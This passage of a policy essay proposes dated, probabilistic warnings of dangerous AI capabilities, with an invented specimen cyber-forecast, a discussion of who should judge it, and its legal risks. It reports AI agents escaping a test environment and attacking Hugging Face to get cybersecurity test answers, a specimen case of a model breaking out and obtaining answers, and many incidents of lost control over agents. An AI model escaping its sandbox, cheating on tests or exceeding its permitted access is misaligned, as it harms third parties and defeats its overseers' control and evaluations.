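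A low probability can also reassure people too much. In another of LeClerc's salting experiments, salting was worthwhile at any chance of a freeze above 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. They may have taken a figure like 20% to mean that a freeze wouldn't happen.

One possible remedy is to compare the risk with its usual level. LeClerc cites an estimate that about 1.25% of smokers get lung cancer, which is low in absolute terms but nearly six times the 0.22% figure for non-smokers. Such comparisons can also frighten people into precautions that aren't worth taking. An AI warning should therefore give the probability, last year's figure and the cost-loss line together. In an invented example, an institute might write: "We see an 8% chance this year, up from 2% last year. Stricter order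 screening is worthwhile for any supplier whose cost-loss line is below 8%."

Explaining how the advice was produced helps much less than giving the probabilities. In a second study, Bolton and Katok told students how the recommendations followed from the probabilities, and found little evidence that this explanation could replace the probabilities. LeClerc also found that students didn't follow the salting advice any better after they learned how the aid worked and that following it would benefit them in the long run.

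Explaining why a particular warning failed is more promising, though researchers have tested it less. LeClerc cites research in which people who could recognise the cause of a false alarm were more tolerant of it. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, but 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few of those thought that forecasters had lied. The National Weather Service doesn't routinely tell the public that a warning has failed or why, so people have to guess which kind it was. An AI developer could publish the test result soon after the deadline passes and say how far the model fell short. It should make clear that a warning that nearly came true still failed, so that the explanation doesn't look like an excuse.

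There is even less evidence on whether admitting an error restores trust. Intuitively it should help, since it distinguishes the warner from someone who says "not yet" after every deadline, and the warner loses little by admitting an error everyone can already see. But trust may be hard to win back by any method. In one of LeClerc's experiments, students who first saw a run of poor forecasts didn't regain their trust when the forecasts improved. Students who had seen probabilities from the start trusted the forecasts more, even when the errors were large. A warner should therefore give a probability in the first warning, because adding one after a failure may look like an attempt to explain it away.

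## What would a complete warning contain, and who should judge it?

A complete warning fits on one page. The example below comes from an imaginary AI developer, and all its numbers and dates are invented. It adapts the cyber tier in METR's August 2025 example framework but raises the length of the challenges from eight hours to 40. Testers can tell whether a model has reached that tier by counting the challenges it solves.

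Suppose that on 1 December 2026 the developer's best model can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a median expert 10 hours, and that this task length has been doubling every four months. Two more doublings would bring it to 40 hours on 1 August 2027.

### A specimen warning

"There is a 70% chance that, by the end of 2027, an outside evaluator will find that one of our models can solve half of a set of hacking challenges that take a professional a full working week."

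| Field | Entry (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Capability | A model working alone breaks into practice systems that a median professional would need 40 hours to break into |
| Test and pass mark | Version 1 of a private test. The model must solve at least 30 of 60 challenges, and then at least 30 of a second 60 |
| Elicitation | Four engineers spend two weeks on prompts and tools, with safeguards off. The model gets one attempt at each challenge and $4,000 of computing |
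| Models covered | Every model the developer has finished training, released or not |
| Window | 1 January to 31 December 2027, with test rounds starting on 1 March, 1 June, 1 September and 1 December |
| 10th percentile | 1 June 2027 round |
| 50th percentile | 1 September 2027 round |
| 90th percentile | 1 December 2028 round |
| Assumptions | The doubling time stays between three and six months, and no pause in training lasts longer than three months. The 70% allows for the chance that these assumptions fail |
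| Fallback | If challenges leak, the evaluator uses a sealed reserve set. If a model solves more than 54 of 60, the evaluator adds 160-hour challenges for the next warning. If the developer withholds a model, the forecast gets the worse of its two possible scores |
| Resolver | A named outside evaluator, which the developer pays in advance. A second evaluator settles disputes |
| Action now | By 1 May the developer will finish securing its models against theft and give maintainers of widely used software early access to its best one. Organisations should replace unsupported software by 1 June if a 10% risk justifies the cost |
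| Publication | By 31 January 2028, whatever the outcome: every score, the number of runs, any departure from these rules, and the Brier score |

The computing limit follows from METR's wording of that eight-hour tier, which covers attacks that cost no more than about what human experts would charge for the same work. If an expert charged $100 an hour, for example, 40 hours of work would cost $4,000. Without a limit, a developer could spend far more than that on each challenge and report a capability that no criminal could afford.

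The second set of challenges makes it less likely that a model passes by luck. If the test had only ten challenges, a model with a true success rate of 40% would solve at least half of them about 37% of the time. With 60 challenges it would pass about 7% of the time, and with two sets of 60 about once in 200. A model with a true success rate of 60% would pass both sets about 92% of the time. But a model at exactly 50% would pass both only about 30% of the time, so the developer should expect the test result to come somewhat later than the ability.

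The assumption about pauses is realistic. After Florida asked a judge in September 2026 to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In the specimen, the forecast still counts if there is a pause. The developer had to include that possibility in its 70%, because a hospital planning its budget needs the overall chance.

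Because the pass mark is one half, the test can't become too easy before it settles this warning. It could be too easy to be useful for the next one, so the evaluator starts adding harder challenges once a model solves nearly all the existing ones.

The developer should test the wording before publishing it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a British government recommendation that thresholds be specific enough for observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has met them. The developer could give three outsiders the specimen warning and ten imaginary test results, then rewrite any rule that leads them to different verdicts.

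### The entry after the window closes

The table shows three ways the record might read in January 2028, again with invented results.

| | Hit | Unmet | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result | 34 and 33 of 60, September round | 22 of 60, December round | 38 of 60, December round, but the model had obtained some of the answers |
| Verdict | Came true, with eight months' lead time | Did not come true | None |
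| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.49 | None, but the developer's count of unresolved warnings rises by one |
| Published explanation | Progress stayed close to the trend | The doubling time lengthened to about eight months | The model broke out of the test environment, and the evaluator could not repeat the round safely in time |
| What follows | A new warning about 160-hour challenges | A new warning with its own probability, if the developer still expects the capability | A new warning, after the evaluator has rebuilt the environment |

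The unresolved case resembles a July 2026 incident in which AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

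A model that breaks into another company to cheat on a hacking test has arguably shown more ability than the test was meant to measure. The specimen still wouldn't count this as the forecast coming true, because nobody knows how long an expert would have needed to do the same, and a badly secured environment may be easy to escape. But the developer should leave the forecast unresolved and report the break-out immediately as a finding about an existing model, without waiting until January.

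A developer whose forecast was about to fail might be tempted to withhold its model so that the warning would be judged "unresolved". Under the specimen, a developer that does this receives the worse of the two possible scores. For a 70% forecast that is 0.49, the same as for an unmet warning, so the developer gains nothing by blocking the test.

### Who should judge it?

| Resolver | Access to unreleased models | Independence | Speed |
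|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full | Weak, since its reputation and a product launch may depend on the verdict | Days |
| An outside evaluator | Whatever the developer grants | Moderate, since it needs the developer's cooperation and often its money | Weeks |
| A government institute | By agreement, or by law where a law provides for it | Strong towards the developer, weaker towards politicians | Weeks to months |
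| A question platform or market | None | Strong, if its staff and traders have no stake | Days after someone publishes a result, but possibly never |

A developer is the quickest and best-informed judge, but it can also decide when to run the test. If a model finishes training in mid-December, the developer can test it before New Year to make the forecast come true, or in January to make it fail. It can also test repeatedly and report the best result. If the rule required only one set of 60 challenges, running five fresh sets would raise the 40% model's chance of passing from about 7% to about 32%. Fixed test dates and a published count of runs prevent both, but only if someone other than the developer controls the schedule.

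OpenAI applies "holistic judgment" to its thresholds. This is sensible when a company is choosing safeguards, but it is too flexible for settling a forecast, because the company would decide how much each piece of evidence counts after seeing all of it.

An outside evaluator is the best judge for the specimen warning. In METR's template, independent evaluators test a new model by default, but the developer can skip them if it finds none qualified or if the model is no riskier than an existing one. An evaluator that hopes for more work from the developer may hesitate to embarrass it. The contract should therefore be signed before the window opens, guarantee access on the four test dates, and let the evaluator publish the verdict without the developer's approval.

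Government institutes look stronger because a law can compel a company to cooperate, but using that power can be slow and may produce little. California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had handed over mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI describes its dealings with the office as constructive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Whoever is right, a resolver with six weeks to reach a verdict doesn't have time for that kind of dispute.

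A government institute would be more useful as the owner of the test. Timing three experts on each of the specimen's 120 challenges would take 14,400 hours, or about seven years of one person's work. If an institute paid for this once and lent the test to approved evaluators, several developers could use it, and readers could compare the developers' forecasts. The institute would also be the natural judge when a result, such as a working attack on a power grid, is too sensitive for a private company to hold.

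Question platforms have no access to unreleased models, so they must rely on what others publish. Metaculus resolved its question about OpenAI's cybersecurity level using OpenAI's own rating, so OpenAI was effectively the judge. But a platform can keep a dated copy of the warning that the developer can't edit, and collect outsiders' probabilities on the first day. If outsiders gave the specimen warning 50% and the capability arrived, their Brier score would be 0.25 and the developer's 0.09, which would suggest that the developer knew something they didn't.

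### Objections to dated warnings

A developer can give a figure such as 70% without claiming more knowledge than it has, though critics may disagree. It should round to the nearest ten points, because it can't distinguish 70% from 73%. Finer distinctions often make no difference to the decision, since a hospital that should act at any risk above 10% will do the same at 60% as at 80%. The specimen also shows how unsure the developer is, with a year and a half between its 10th and 90th percentiles. If the developer wrote "soon" instead, it would be just as uncertain, but the hospital couldn't tell how uncertain.

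Deadlines can also make people complacent. A hospital manager who reads "by the end of 2027" may plan to start work in November, even though there is an even chance that the capability will arrive by the September round. Some readers will make this mistake however carefully the developer writes. The best protection is to display the date for action more prominently than the end of the window. In the specimen that date is 1 June, when the developer puts the risk at 10%.

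A developer could protect its record by choosing a window so wide that the forecast is almost certain to come true. If it gave the same capability a 95% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, and the capability arrived by then, the forecast's Brier score would be 0.0025, far better than the specimen's 0.09. A reader should compare each forecast with other people's forecasts for the same window. If outsiders also said 95%, the developer has shown no special knowledge. It would also help to require every warning to include a probability for some date within the next 12 months, even if that probability is only 2%.

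Companies might also time their warnings to attract investors or influence a law. A developer might announce a frightening forecast the week before a vote on rules that would hurt its smaller rivals. Publishing on fixed dates, such as 1 January and 1 July, would make this harder, particularly if developers had to publish reassuring forecasts too. The score is a weaker deterrent, because it comes long after the vote. Before voting, legislators should ask outside forecasters for their own estimates.

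Forecasts can reveal product plans. If the 50th percentile suddenly moved from September to June, a competitor might guess that a large model was nearly ready. Quarterly rounds and rounded probabilities make such plans harder to infer, and pooled forecasts of the kind the EU's AI Office has discussed would make them harder still. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) offers a model for protecting the remaining secrets. It lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it requires, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could treat the assumptions behind its forecast the same way and leave the dates and probabilities visible.

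Attackers can also read a warning, but the date is more useful to defenders. A hospital may need nine months to replace its software, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it becomes available. The specimen does not publish the challenges, the elicitation methods or any unfixed software flaws, which are the parts that would really help an attacker.

The last problem is that a developer's staff can cause the outcome they forecast. They could make the warning come true by training the model on similar challenges, or make the warning fail by delaying a model. If they train the model until it passes, the hospital has still received a correct warning, but the success is better evidence of the company's plans than of its forecasting skill. The public would sometimes want a delay. A developer that postpones a dangerous model should accept the unmet forecast and explain it, so it shouldn't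 tie anyone's pay to the forecasting record. It also shouldn't let staff bet on the result, because an employee could profit by moving a training run a few weeks.

### Warnings as evidence in court

Company lawyers have their own reason to dislike dated warnings. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) note that product liability depends heavily on whether a harm was foreseeable and whether the company knew about it. The companies that warn most honestly therefore create the most evidence against themselves. VandeHei and Allen expect the lawyers to push for less candour, and call that the rational legal move.

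Plaintiffs are already using such statements. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, asking for an order to stop the development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) builds much of its introduction from the companies' own words:

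| Warning the complaint cites | Probability | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, 2015: AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" | "Most likely" | None |
| Dario Amodei, 2025: the future of AI may go "really, really badly" | About 25% | None |
| Google DeepMind: AI may match human intelligence and could cause severe harm | "Plausibly" | 2030, for the intelligence only |
| Anthropic, November 2026: insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident | None | None |

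None of these remarks gives both a probability and a deadline for harm, yet the complaint includes them. The nonprofits agree with the warnings, writing that the companies "are not wrong". A company that replaced its dated forecasts with remarks like these would still give plaintiffs something to quote.

The suit shows what plaintiffs find useful, which may differ from what persuades a judge. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the suit calls five practices unlawful, including deploying systems that hack third parties, and that no court had ruled on it by 13 November. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are sceptical about suing to stop AI before disaster strikes.

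California's suit is more threatening to a company that issues warnings, because it concerns an attack that happened. The California Attorney General calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and an order to end them. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

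A dated forecast would probably have made the state's argument easier, since it would have shown roughly when OpenAI expected the danger. But the attorney general's main complaint is that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses, while assuring the public that its safeguards were sound. OpenAI could have avoided that accusation only by having better safeguards or making more modest promises, not by keeping quiet about the danger.

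A stated probability also has a particular use in a negligence case. In a well-known opinion of 1947, the American judge Learned Hand described a defendant as negligent if

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. This is the cost-loss rule again, applied by a court after the event. Suppose a developer skipped a $10 million precaution against a $200 million loss. The specimen's 70% is the chance that a model will pass a test. If the chance of an attack once a model can pass is 5%, P is 3.5%, the expected loss is $7 million, and skipping the precaution was defensible. If a plaintiff instead takes the 70% as P, the expected loss is $140 million and the developer looks reckless. Courts seldom do this arithmetic literally, but a developer should still state that its probability refers to the capability and not to the harm.

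The riskiest line in the specimen is probably the promise to secure the developer's models by 1 May. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that plaintiffs may present a company's public statements and internal policies as a duty it set for itself and failed to meet. If thieves steal a model in July and the work is unfinished, the warning will show that the developer knew the danger, chose a deadline and missed it. If the developer finished the work in April, the same warning is some of its best evidence that it took care. VandeHei and Allen expect defence lawyers to argue that the companies spoke openly about dangers and worked to reduce them. A developer should therefore promise only the safeguards it has the staff and money to finish.

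California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith gives limited protection. It applies to Senate Bill 53's own ban on misleading statements and doesn't mention negligence or the unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws behind the two November suits.

### Would confidential filing help?

California's Senate Bill 53 already provides a confidential channel for reporting risks. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and only officials who need to see them have access. A developer could attach a dated forecast to each summary.

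The exemption would stop a journalist from getting the forecast from the state, but it wouldn't by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy during a lawsuit. The state may also share reports of critical safety incidents with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

Secrecy can make a company's position worse. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state now uses the larger number in a suit that accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. A developer that privately gave a regulator a 70% forecast while telling customers that the danger was remote could face the same accusation. A confidential forecast would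 also fail to reach the hospital that was supposed to replace its software by June.

It would be better for the developer to publish the capability, dates, probabilities and promised actions, and file the sensitive assumptions confidentially. The developer would have little to fear if someone compared the public and confidential versions, because the numbers would match.

Changes in the law could reduce the legal risk a company takes by warning openly. Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, proposes strict liability for frontier AI developers, so that victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. A company would owe damages whether or not it had foreseen the harm, so staying silent would save it much less. A court could still take its past warnings into account when considering punitive damages.

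Legislators could also adapt a rule that American courts apply to repairs. If an owner fixes a staircase after someone falls, the victim generally can't use the repair to prove that the owner was negligent, because otherwise owners might leave stairs broken. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using a dated forecast to prove negligence. It would need limits, or a company that privately expected a disaster could use it to avoid liability. The protection should cover only forecasts that the developer published on schedule, and it shouldn't excuse a developer for missing the safety deadlines it set itself.

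Even without new laws, developers that don't publish warnings may come to face more legal risk. Lawfare notes that courts deciding whether a developer was negligent consider whether it followed the industry's safety standards. If most developers began publishing dated warnings, a plaintiff could argue that a developer that hadn't done so fell short of those standards.
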